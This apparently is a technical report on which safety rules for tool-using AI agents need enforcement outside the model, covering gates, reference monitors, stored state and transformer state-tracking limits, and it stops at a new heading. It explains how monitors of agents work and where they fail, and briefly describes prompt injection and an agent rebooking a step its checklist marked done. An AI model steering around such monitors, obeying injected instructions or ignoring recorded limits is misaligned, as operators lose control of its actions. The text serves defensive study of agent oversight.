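# Which AI safety properties need enforcement outside the model

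## Background on agents, action traces and safety rules

An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools (email, payments, code) over many steps to complete a task. People who deploy agents want them to follow rules, and some rules take more information to check than others. Reading one message is enough to check "never write an insult", but checking "never pay one supplier more than $500 a day" requires knowing about earlier payments, because whether a $100 transfer is allowed depends on how much the supplier has already received that day. Enforcing a spending cap therefore requires a record of past payments and a way to stop a payment that would exceed the cap. Each of these could be in the model or in the software around it.

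### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words and pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that could come next. One evaluation of the function is called a forward pass. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred passes.

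The numbers that define the function are its weights. Training sets them through an optimisation procedure that adjusts billions of weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data improve. A forward pass reads the weights but does not change them, so in ordinary deployment they stay the same between training runs. A model that handled a transfer at nine in the morning has the same weights at ten. An operator could in principle train the model again in between, but training is a separate and expensive procedure, and one set of weights usually serves many unrelated users.

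News therefore reaches the model through its context window, which is the text it can read when it produces its next output. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and whatever the tools have returned. It has a maximum length. When a task outgrows it, the surrounding software has to cut or summarise older material, and a new session starts with only what that software loads. If no trace of the nine o'clock transfer is in the window, the transfer might as well never have happened as far as the next output is concerned. (How reliably models keep count of things that *are* in the window is a separate, empirical matter.)

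The model produces only text, so to act, it writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as `transfer(Dana, 100)`. An ordinary program reads the request, calls the bank and adds the bank's reply to the context window. The model then continues from the updated context. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

The model's decision and its effect on the world are separate events, with conventional software in between. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, builds on this separation. The agent proposes a call, a monitor checks it against stored state, and the application runs the tool only after the call passes. In the paper's main example, an agent may send a report to Alice once. The monitor charges the attempt to a quota before the mail tool runs, so it rejects a retry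 even when the first attempt failed. A mail-server error could therefore leave Alice without her report, but after an error the application may be unable to determine whether the message was sent. The agent can propose any call, but it cannot raise the quota or issue itself an approval.

### An assistant under three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint on what checks of this kind can and cannot guarantee, follows one example throughout, and it is a good one to keep in mind. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, under three policies:

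- **P1:** never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **P2:** never let the total transferred to any one recipient in a day exceed a fixed cap.
- **P3:** after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

If P2 sets a cap of $500 and Dana has already received $300 and $150 today, another $100 to Dana breaks the rule, but $50 does not. Sending the $100 to Omar, or to Dana after midnight, is also allowed. The text of `transfer(Dana, 100)` is the same whether the transfer is allowed or forbidden. Ray handles this with one counter for each recipient and day. If the counter stands at *spent*, a transfer of *v* may go ahead only when *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because anyone who can change it can get around the cap.

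P3 needs much less memory, only a single yes-or-no fact. But that fact can come from outside the conversation, for instance when the user clicks a button on a settings page while the assistant is halfway through a batch of messages.

P1 is also awkward because it requires judging whether the body contains personal data. Looking up the recipient is trivial, but this judgment depends on what the text means. Ray assumes that only a classifier or a second model can make it, and that either will sometimes be wrong. P2 and P3 require no such judgment once the software has the right data.

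### Traces, policies and gates

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions and their results. Dana's two payments, followed by an email to Omar, are a short trace. A policy is a rule that defines which traces are acceptable. Mathematically, it is the set of those traces, so P2 is the set of traces in which no recipient's daily total exceeds the cap. A policy is a history-dependent property when whether an action is allowed depends on earlier events as well as on the action itself.

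Whether an action is safe can depend on earlier actions, which is easy to miss when each action looks harmless on its own. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that runs three commands. It uploads a status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor has to allow the first and refuse the second. No filter that examines commands one at a time can do that. The Tether monitor can, because it keeps a sensitivity label for every file and passes the label along when the agent copies the contents.

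Those labels are external state, meaning facts about past events or the world that software stores and updates outside the model's weights and context. Other examples would be the counter for Dana, the record of a revocation, and the list of approved recipients, if that list is stored in a database and not in the prompt.

A gate is the component that acts on such facts. In Ray's definition, it takes as input the actions that have already taken effect, the newly proposed action and any judges' scores. Before the proposed action takes effect, the gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another, such as saving an email as a draft when the agent asked to send it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for software-engineering agents, works the same way at a lower level, on the requests that programs make to the operating system. Unlike tools that watch events and react afterwards, it intercepts each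 request before the system executes it, so a denied operation never happens.

Reacting after an action is enough in some cases, such as when a deleted file can be restored from a backup, but too late in others. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, repeat an example from earlier work in which a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then treat the email as never sent. The reply exists only if the email was really sent, and the same problem arises with much of what agents do.

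Ray requires a gate to be both *sound* and *transparent*. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never interferes with an agent that would have complied anyway. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking every action, but achieving both properties is hard.

A gate provides external enforcement if it can stop an action whatever the model decides. Reminding the model of the spending cap in its prompt does not qualify, and neither does training it to respect caps, however well either works in practice, because both depend on the model's decision.

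### Safety and liveness in the formal sense

The theory of gates borrows the distinction between safety and liveness properties from the study of concurrent programs, where many processes run at once and share resources. Informally, a safety property holds if some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property holds if some good thing eventually does. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definition of liveness, alongside a formal definition of safety.

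In what follows, *P* is the set of acceptable traces. We treat a run that stops as repeating its last state forever, so every full trace is infinite. *P* is a safety property if every unacceptable trace σ has some point *i* such that the first *i* steps of σ, followed by any continuation β, give a trace outside *P*. Those first *i* steps are a bad prefix, meaning that the policy is violated no matter what comes next. The term "bad prefix" is Ray's; Alpern and Schneider call such a partial execution "irremediable".

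*P* is a liveness property if every finite trace α has a continuation β such that α followed by β is in *P*. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because any finite trace can still be extended to one that complies.

"Do not open the exam paper before the bell" is a safety property. Once a candidate opens the paper early, no later good behaviour can undo the violation. "Give the neighbour back her ladder" is a liveness property. However long the ladder has been missing, it could still be returned, so no finite stretch of observation proves a violation. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If the ladder is due back by Sunday and is still missing at midnight that day, the events so far form a bad prefix. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same point about access to a computer's resources. The rule "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property,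 but it becomes one if it limits the wait to a fixed number of seconds.

P1, P2 and P3 are all safety properties. For P2, the bad prefix ends with the transfer that takes Dana past $500. A refund the next morning does not undo the violation, because the rule as written counts only transfers, not balances.

Many sensible instructions combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Pay every approved invoice, and pay none of them twice" requires that each invoice is eventually paid (liveness) and that none is paid twice (safety). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A gate can refuse a second payment, but refusing actions will not get an invoice paid if the agent never proposes to pay it.

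This sense of "safety" is much narrower than the one in "AI safety". *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys how researchers try to make learned systems safer. It lists work on estimating a system's uncertainty, detecting inputs unlike its training data, and making its decisions robust and interpretable. None of this work forbids particular traces, and the survey notes that none of it gives strict guarantees. AI safety also includes the question of whether a system has good aims.

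A rule can be a safety property in the formal sense even if it isn't a good one. For example, "Never send email on a Tuesday" is a safety property. An agent can also do something terrible while satisfying every policy it is under, if nobody thought to forbid that action.

### The reference monitor

The idea of checking every action outside the program that requests it is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users with different clearances. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that the real danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Keeping outsiders off the system does not stop such a user, so the defence has to be part of whatever controls the running of programs.

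The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that carries this out:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any code exempt from checking becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the same standards as the monitor.
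- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) interprets the size requirement more precisely, to mean that someone must be able to prove the mechanism correct.

The Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the time, shows how demanding this is. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor might. But programs had to call the operating system for basic jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If we treat the operating system itself as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. On tampering, Anderson pointed to the number of successful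 break-ins during security exercises.

The concept was also explicitly limited to systems where each user's identity was known and physical security and communications were adequate.

Recent work on agents reuses the design almost unchanged, with the model in place of the suspect program. Sistla and colleagues assume that an adversary may control everything the agent does, either as a malicious user or through prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a web page or an email steer the model that reads them. The adversary may also know the full policy, and its only limit is that it cannot bypass or alter the monitor. This assumption is pessimistic about a model that will usually be trying to help, but it has the advantage that the guarantee does not depend on how good the model is.

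The 1972 design placed both the list of permissions and the power to refuse outside the suspect program, but a system can also place only one of them outside. If the payments assistant has a tool that looks up how much Dana has received today, the state is external, but the assistant can still propose a transfer that breaks the cap, and the bank will pay it. If a gate blocks every attempt to close the user's account, the refusal is external and needs no record of anything. P2 seems to need both external state and external refusal, though a model could also try to keep the tally in its context window and decline the transfer on its own. For each rule, we therefore need to ask both where the state that the verdict depends on must be kept and where the refusal must happen.

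## Sorting safety properties by the information needed to judge them

Where a rule's state must be kept depends first on the information needed to judge correctly whether the rule is followed. The table sorts safety properties by the least information that a judge who makes no mistakes would need to always reach the right verdict.

| A correct verdict needs | Two properties | Where that information is |
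|---|---|---|
| The action alone | Never call the tool that closes an account. Never send more than $5,000 in one transfer. | In the proposed call |
| Earlier steps in the session | Read personal data only after running a privacy check. Do not repeat a finished step unless the user orders a redo. | In the context window, unless the software has cut it |
| Events in other sessions or agents | Keep each recipient's daily total under a cap (P2). Do not trade a company's shares once a cooperating agent has read its deal files. | Outside the context window, unless some software loads it |
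| Facts in the world | Send nothing after the user revokes access (P3). Pay an invoice only if the manager really approved it. | In a clock, a database or a person's decision, and it can change while the agent works |
| Comparison between traces | The meeting times an assistant offers must not depend on why its user is busy. The price a customer sees must not depend on their medical record. | In no single trace |
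| Meaning | Never email personal data to someone off the approved list (P1). Never send a threat. | In the text, but extracting it takes a fallible judge |

Many real rules need information from more than one row: P1 also needs the list of approved recipients, and P2 a trusted clock.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) divides rules into four classes: rules about the current call, rules about data from earlier in the trace (such as where a payee's details came from), rules with a time limit (such as consent within the last 24 hours), and rules about the meaning of free text. These classes suit the paper's purpose of finding a logic for writing the rules down. For deciding where state has to be stored, it matters more whether the agent could have the information at all. The table therefore separates earlier steps in the same session, which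 the context window may still hold, from events in other sessions.

Comparison between traces is probably the least familiar row. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, illustrate it with a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose that her free slots are the same in two different weeks. The assistant offers Tuesday when the busy block is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine alone, because she is free on both days. Only the pair reveals that the reason affected the offer. A rule of this kind is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of traces compared with one another. (Noninterference, the ban on secret inputs affecting public outputs, is the standard example.)

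Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violations of such a rule. Every run complies when considered alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm. A monitor could block every offer once the assistant has opened the calendar, but that would block the honest offers too. Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as judges, which approved almost all the offending actions when they saw them one at a time but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

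The assistant can obey the rule without seeing other runs, because it only has to ignore the reasons. When Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6, it resisted every kind of violation they tried, and they credit the model's behaviour rather than a monitor. For P2, however, an agent that doesn't know what Dana has received cannot ensure that it keeps to the cap without also refusing payments it should make.

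### Two histories, one context

Suppose two different histories, A and B, leave a model with the same context window, and the agent is considering the same action in both cases. The policy requires allowing the action after A but blocking it after B.

Let *p* be the probability that the model goes ahead. Only the weights, the context and the random choice of tokens affect *p*, and none of these differs between the two cases, so *p* doesn't either. After A, the model wrongly blocks with probability 1 − *p*. After B, it wrongly allows with probability *p*. Adding the two errors gives

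false-block rate + miss rate = (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1.

Suppose the cap in P2 is $1,000 and the agent is considering paying Dana $600. If Dana has received nothing today, the payment is allowed. If another session paid her $600 this morning, the payment would bring her total to $1,200 and break the cap. The current session's context is the same in both cases, because it contains the user's request but nothing about the morning. The model therefore pays with the same probability *p* in both. If *p* is 90%, the model blocks 10% of the good payments and lets through 90% of the bad ones. If *p* is 5%, it lets through 5% of the bad payments but blocks 95% of the good ones. Training can move *p* anywhere between 0 and 1, but it cannot make *p* high in one case and low in the other.

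A model can have high average accuracy and still provide no protection. If only 2% of such requests come after an earlier payment, a model that always pays is right 98% of the time but misses every violation. In general, if a share *q* of the requests should be blocked, the lowest overall error that any training can reach is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*, and the model reaches it by always giving the answer that suits the more common case.

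A context can also contain hints about the history. The user might write "here's the second instalment", which makes an earlier payment more likely. The two errors can then sum to less than 1, but not to less than 1 − *d*. Here *d* is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of possible contexts. If the hints are weak and *d* is 0.2, the errors still sum to at least 0.8.

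Something like this happened when Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. Their monitor checked five rules, such as "no destructive action without an earlier approval". But the recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor lacked the history it needed and could only flag every risky type of action. On banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the ordinary runs, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to about 82%. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

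*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia et al., 2026) proves a more general version for monitors that watch an agent over many rounds of work. If everything the monitor sees has the same probability distribution in an attack as in a harmless run, it raises the alarm equally often in both, however capable it is. To catch 95% of attacks, it would have to interrupt 95% of harmless runs. Storing more of the same observations does not help, because the record would still lack the information that distinguishes an attack from a harmless run. Perfect detection becomes possible if the monitor also receives outside evidence that reliably differs between the two.

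Wu and colleagues also ran a test that comes close to the two-histories setting. They paired each attack with a clean task that had the same instructions, environment and tools and differed only in an outside record, such as when someone issued an authorisation. Under a defence that resets after every task, the attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time and the clean tasks 97.3%, as we would expect from a system that cannot tell them apart. With persistent records and checks on them, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time and the clean tasks 96.9%. They built each attack to break a rule that their system checks, so the result shows that the checks work but doesn't show how well the system would handle attacks that someone else designed.

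Any decision-maker with no record of the morning's payment would fail in the same way, whether it was a language model, a gate or a human clerk. Pandey and colleagues saw a related failure in 22 of 60 runs, where an agent made disclosures that were each within the user's consent but together went beyond it. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, whereas one that took the combination into account eliminated the problem. The two-histories argument therefore shows that P2 needs external state, but not that the refusal must be external too.

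The argument applies to properties that depend on other sessions or on facts in the world, including a revocation that arrives after the software has assembled the context. It applies to earlier steps in the same session only once the software has cut them from the context window. It doesn't apply to questions of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data, because a judge that gets this wrong has misread text it had.

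### Monitors with limited memory

Fong (2004) applied this reasoning to ordinary programs in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*. He asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it stores only part of a program's history. His main case is a monitor that stores the set of actions it has granted, but not their order. He calls this a shallow history.

Suppose a policy permits only the action sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. The next action must then be *c* after *ab* and *d* after *ba*, but the monitor stores the same set, {*a*, *b*}, in both cases. If it allows *c* after *ab*, it also allows *c* after *ba*, which violates the policy. If it refuses *c*, it blocks a permitted sequence. A monitor that stores the order of the actions can enforce the policy. This is the two-histories argument without the probabilities, and with the monitor's memory in place of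 the context window.

Fong then generalises from sets to any way of summarising the past. A summary groups some histories together, and the monitor has to treat all the histories in a group alike. He proves that the monitor can enforce strictly more policies if its summary draws strictly finer distinctions. A monitor with the full history is at the top of this ordering, and a monitor with no memory, which can enforce only rules about the action alone, is at the bottom.

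Not all summaries can be ranked in this way. Which histories a summary distinguishes matters more than how much memory it uses. Java's stack inspection, for example, tracks only the calls that are still in progress, so it can enforce "no *b* while *a* is running" but not "no *b* once *a* has run". A shallow history can enforce the second policy but not the first.

A monitor can enforce some useful policies with very little information. The Chinese Wall policy stops a consultant who has seen one company's files from opening those of a competitor. To enforce it, the monitor needs only the set of files each consultant has opened, not their order. P2 requires more information, because a set cannot distinguish one $100 payment to Dana from five. However, Fong notes that adding a position number to each event restores everything the shallow history lost, since the first and fifth payments are then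 different members of the set. The policies a monitor can enforce therefore depend on both what each logged event contains and how the monitor stores the events.

### Putting the missing fact into the context

The obvious reply to the two-histories argument is that, before the model decides about the $600, software could add a note to its context that Dana has already received $600 today. The two histories then produce different contexts, and *p* can be close to 1 in one case and close to 0 in the other.

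This works, but some program outside the model had to record the morning's payment, keep the total and fetch it at the right moment. The state is therefore already external, and only the refusal is left to the model, as with a lookup tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such storage as ordinary engineering for an agent that works over many runs, which should keep its progress in a file or database.

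The one exception is when an operator sends every payment through a single session whose context window is long enough to hold them all. Judging P2 would then require only the earlier steps in the session and a clock. This stops working when the window fills up or a second agent gets access to the same account.

That leaves three arrangements to compare for a rule like P2:

- With no shared state, the two errors sum to 1 whenever the contexts are the same.
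- With external state and the model deciding, the errors have no such floor. They depend on whether the model reads the total, adds correctly and acts on the answer, and in principle it could do so every time.
- With external state and a gate deciding, the model's reliability no longer matters for the cap. The errors depend on whether the stored total is right and whether any payment can get around the gate.

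A model given the information it needs to judge an action may still fail to use it. Ray tested this with pairs of byte-identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from an untrusted tool result. A judge that sees only the action scores 50% on these pairs by design. When Ray also gave the judges the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, and one with 3 billion did so in 56.1%. A model with half a billion parameters stayed at 50%.

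*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating external state from external enforcement. In simulated procurement projects, a user asked an agent to carry out steps such as choosing a vendor or obtaining an insurance certificate. The agent had to perform each eligible step once when asked, refuse cancelled or premature steps, and repeat a finished step only if the user ordered a redo. The researchers kept the model and the episodes the same and varied how the record of finished steps reached the agent. The figures below are for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, run without a reasoning step before each turn.

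| What the agent had | Share of episodes that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 0.38 |
| An accurate checklist every turn | 0.55 |
| An instruction every turn saying what the record implied | 0.84 |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that refused violating actions | 0.98 |

In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent with the checklist noted in its reply that the step was already marked as done, then booked it a second time. The checklist was correct and stored outside the model, and the model had clearly read it, but nothing stopped the second booking.

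The gate did better than the checklist, even though the checklist was always right and the gate used a plan that the model had extracted from the user's brief, with any mistakes uncorrected. A dummy policy that tried to book every request scored 0.99 behind the gate, so the agent's judgment contributed very little to the high score.

Every method short of the gate improved with more capable agents, however, so a stronger model would probably do better with the checklist alone. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before each turn, the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly. On PM-Bench, a separate test where the system must infer from free text whether an action is due, enforcing that judgment lowered a 35-billion-parameter model's score below what it got with the bare transcript. A gate helps when the answer can be read from the record and the agent often gets it wrong, but if the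 gate relies on a guess, the agent cannot overrule a bad one.

### A policy function and eight policies

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a general format for such rules. They write each policy *j* as a function:

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P*<sub>i</sub>, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the path (the steps the agent has completed so far), *s*\* is the agent's proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains. The output is the probability that the action violates the policy. The same inputs must give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

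They apply the format to eight policies:

| Policy | What counts against the action | Agent | Path | Action | Shared state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | The agent's definition has changed since registration | ✓ | | | |
| Documentation | The agent has no registered purpose, risk class or owner | ✓ | | | |
| Personal-data check | The action reads personal data and no check came before it | | ✓ | ✓ | |
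| Approval required | A high-risk agent acts externally with no earlier approval step | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Data exfiltration | Data would leave after the agent touched sensitive material | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Information barrier | The agent has data from one side of a barrier and the action involves the other | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Execution bounds | The number of steps approaches a maximum | | ✓ | | |
| Time restriction | The time is outside permitted hours | ✓ | | | |

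Of the eight policies, those on data exfiltration and execution bounds give a graded score, and the other six give a yes or no. Kaptein and colleagues keep a few running values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether an approval has occurred and the number of steps, so the software does not have to reread the whole path at every step. In Fong's terms, this summary is enough because it distinguishes any two histories that the eight policies treat differently.

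Kaptein and colleagues misclassify the time restriction. They list it as depending only on the agent and as something software can check before the task starts, but whether an agent complies depends on the time, which is a fact about the world. An agent allowed to work until five o'clock would pass the check at 4:55 and could still be working at six. The check therefore has to read the time again before each action, perhaps through Σ.

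The approval policy requires only that an approval step appear somewhere in the path, so a manager's approval of one email would also cover every later external action in the task. Kekatos and colleagues describe a stricter form that ties the approval to a particular object and time window, but even then, an entry recording an approval does not establish that a person gave it.

The eight policies also barely cover two rows of the earlier table. None of them compares traces, and the exfiltration policy assumes that every data source already has a sensitivity label, so someone must judge what the data means before the policy runs.

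To combine policies, Kaptein and colleagues compute the chance that the action violates at least one of them, *v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π<sub>j</sub>). If three policies each return 0.2, *v* is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. The formula is exact only if the violations are independent, which seems unlikely when several policies respond to the same sensitive file. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can add up to a block that no single policy would justify. They also say that current implementations often use the scores as rough measures of severity rather than tested probabilities.

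### What "enforced at runtime" assumes

Kaptein and colleagues claim that a policy whose violation depends on earlier steps can "only be enforced at runtime". Part of this claim is sound. The model chooses its path as it goes, and the same task can produce different paths on different runs, so there is no path to evaluate before the run starts.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes a guard, which examines a program before it runs, from a monitor, which watches the program's actions and can stop it. The paper proves that a monitor can stop every forbidden action without stopping any permitted one if and only if a computer can decide, for any finite trace, whether that trace is forbidden. For P2, a monitor with access to the payment records can decide this with one addition and one comparison, without having to predict what the agent might do next.

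The word "only" is harder to defend. An operator can fully enforce the rule "send no external email after reading the deal database" before the agent's first step by never giving it an email tool. In Ray's terms, this is sound because it prevents every violation, but not transparent because it also blocks acceptable emails. So the claim of Kaptein and colleagues holds if enforcement must also let every acceptable action through, but not if preventing violations is enough.

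Ordinary programs are another exception, because an analyst can sometimes prove in advance that every possible run complies. Banerjee and Naumann worked on such checks for confidentiality policies in programs whose permissions depend on which code ran earlier. The analyst has to work out the program's possible steps from its code. A language model's weights don't contain a readable list of steps, so this approach helps much less with an agent, though it could still apply to the conventional software around the model.

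The claim also assumes that the model itself cannot enforce a policy. Kaptein and colleagues hold that prompting enforces nothing, and by the same reasoning neither would training. On this definition, a model that saw the correct total and refused every excessive transfer in a million attempts would still not have enforced the cap. The definition is sensible if we want a guarantee. But a model that checks a running total before each payment is also acting at runtime, so the need for a mechanism outside the model comes from the definition of "enforce", not from the policy's dependence on the path.

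Kaptein and colleagues do make the missing distinction elsewhere in the paper. Compliance is voluntary if the agent can choose whether to consult the policy engine, and enforced if no action can execute without passing through it. They describe an implementation by Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated, in which agents call the engine before each step. This counts as enforced if the surrounding program makes the call every time, because the model cannot skip it. If the model chooses when to call, the engine only supplies external state and the model still decides. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't measure how much the difference matters in practice. The case for refusing actions outside the model has to rest on how often models act wrongly on facts they already have, and on how much harm one wrong action can do.

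## What a trained model can track without outside help

How often a model acts wrongly on facts it already has depends partly on what it can work out from them. Training works best in a single session whose context window holds the whole history, where the two-histories argument does not apply. Even there, theorists have found a limit on what a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can compute from its context, but the limit affects few of the rules that operators want to enforce. The stronger reasons for outside help are measured error rates and instructions that are lost during long runs.

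### The limit on a single forward pass

A transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. At every token position, each layer computes a weighted average of information from earlier positions, an operation called attention, and then applies a small calculation to the result. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process but doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that have to happen one after another stays the same regardless of the input's length.

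Some problems seem to need more steps in sequence as they grow. Suppose five people occupy five rooms and a list records their swaps in order, such as Ana with Ben, then Ben with Carla. The final arrangement depends on the order of the swaps. With three people, two running counts are a shortcut to the final arrangement. Five is the smallest number of people for which no shortcut of that kind exists.

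Complexity theorists study such problems with circuits, networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how much work has to happen in sequence. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve at every input length, using gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. In the class NC1, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains more problems, but nobody has proved it.

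Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, draws on earlier proofs for the argument about transformers, which has four steps:

1. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a TC0 circuit can reproduce a transformer's forward pass if the model has a fixed number of layers and "log precision", meaning that the bits in each internal number grow only with the logarithm of the input length. Attention mostly adds up long lists of numbers, which counting gates can do at constant depth, and a fixed number of layers only stacks a fixed number of such circuits.
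2. Barrington showed in 1989 that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five items is NC1-complete. A very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into a problem of this kind.
3. A transformer that could compose these permutations at every length would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0.
4. So if the two classes differ, no such transformer exists.

Because the theorem concerns success at every length, it leaves open success at any particular length. A model can track long sequences by composing neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Each extra layer doubles the length it can handle, so ten layers could in principle handle 1,024 swaps.

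### Written reasoning and learned shortcuts

The limit applies to one forward pass, but a model that writes out intermediate steps runs a new pass for every token and can read what it has written. If it writes down the arrangement after each swap, it needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap to continue. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states this way if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. An agent that reasons in text before it acts is therefore not subject to the limit, as long as it writes out the steps.

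Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied what small transformers learn when they have to answer without written steps. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations to predict the current arrangement after each one. To find out how the models did this, they copied internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from each layer.

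Some models showed the pattern expected from composing the swaps in pairs. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then composed in pairs to find the right one among those left. Even the order of the training data could decide which method a model learned. No model showed signs of simulating the swaps one at a time.

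Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, but their accuracy fell steeply beyond that. The models that composed in pairs from the start generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. If larger models behave similarly, an operator who tests an agent on runs of 100 steps learns little about how it will perform on runs of 300. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

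In Lee's experiments, writing out intermediate steps helped Qwen3.8-27B track state much more accurately. The model had to give the state after a series of events, each a permutation of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 two-event sequences right and usually erred by copying the latest event as the new state. With written steps, it got 96 of 100 right. It remained accurate up to 32 events, using about 240 tokens per event, but at 256 events it tracked only one of four sequences correctly throughout.

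The 27-billion-parameter model seems to have scored 3 out of 100 because it was given only instructions and no training on the task, which training could probably fix. The theorem doesn't explain the score, since a constant-depth circuit can easily handle two events, and much smaller models handled 100 in a single pass after researchers trained them on the task.

### Where ordinary safety rules fall

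Few safety rules require tracking permutations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal, 2026) sorts tracking problems into four nested classes by what an update may do to a stored value. The safety rules in the last column are examples added for this report.

| What an update may do | In code | A rule that needs this kind of state |
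|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | `let x = 4` | Send nothing after the user revokes access for good |
| Replace a value | `x = 2` | Send only while access is on, where the user can switch it off and on |
| Add to a value that wraps round | `x = (x + 1) mod 10` | Send every tenth payment to a person for review |
| Move values between variables | `x, y = y, x` | Never upload the confidential inventory, whichever file now contains it |

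Only the last class contains permutation tracking. A log-precision transformer with an idealised form of attention can solve everything in the first three, at every length. But this result depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and with a fixed number of bits per number, a standard transformer can solve only the first class in full.

The daily cap in P2 belongs in the second class. The total only rises until it resets at midnight, and once it passes the cap, the size of the excess doesn't matter. The theorem therefore gives no reason to keep flags, caps or simple counters outside the model. It is relevant to sensitivity labels that follow data from file to file, because a series of copies can swap the contents of two files using a third. Even then, it would matter only for very long runs in which the agent writes nothing down.

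Trained transformers don't reliably do what transformers can compute in principle, though. Petty and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on StateBench, a set of artificial problems from all four classes. The models did well on the first two classes. On the last two, which include the additions that wrap round, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. A model that checks a spending cap doesn't need wrap-around addition, but it does need to add up a long list of numbers, so the result is a reason to doubt that counting is trivial for it.

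Some of that failure came from the test conditions. When Lee reran part of the benchmark with a limit of 16,384 output tokens, Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 long addition problems and ran out of tokens on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol hit the limit only twice but solved just 1 of the 30. With four times the token limit and more reasoning effort, it solved 4. When it could write and run a program instead, it solved 25.

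### A thousand swaps, with and without a register

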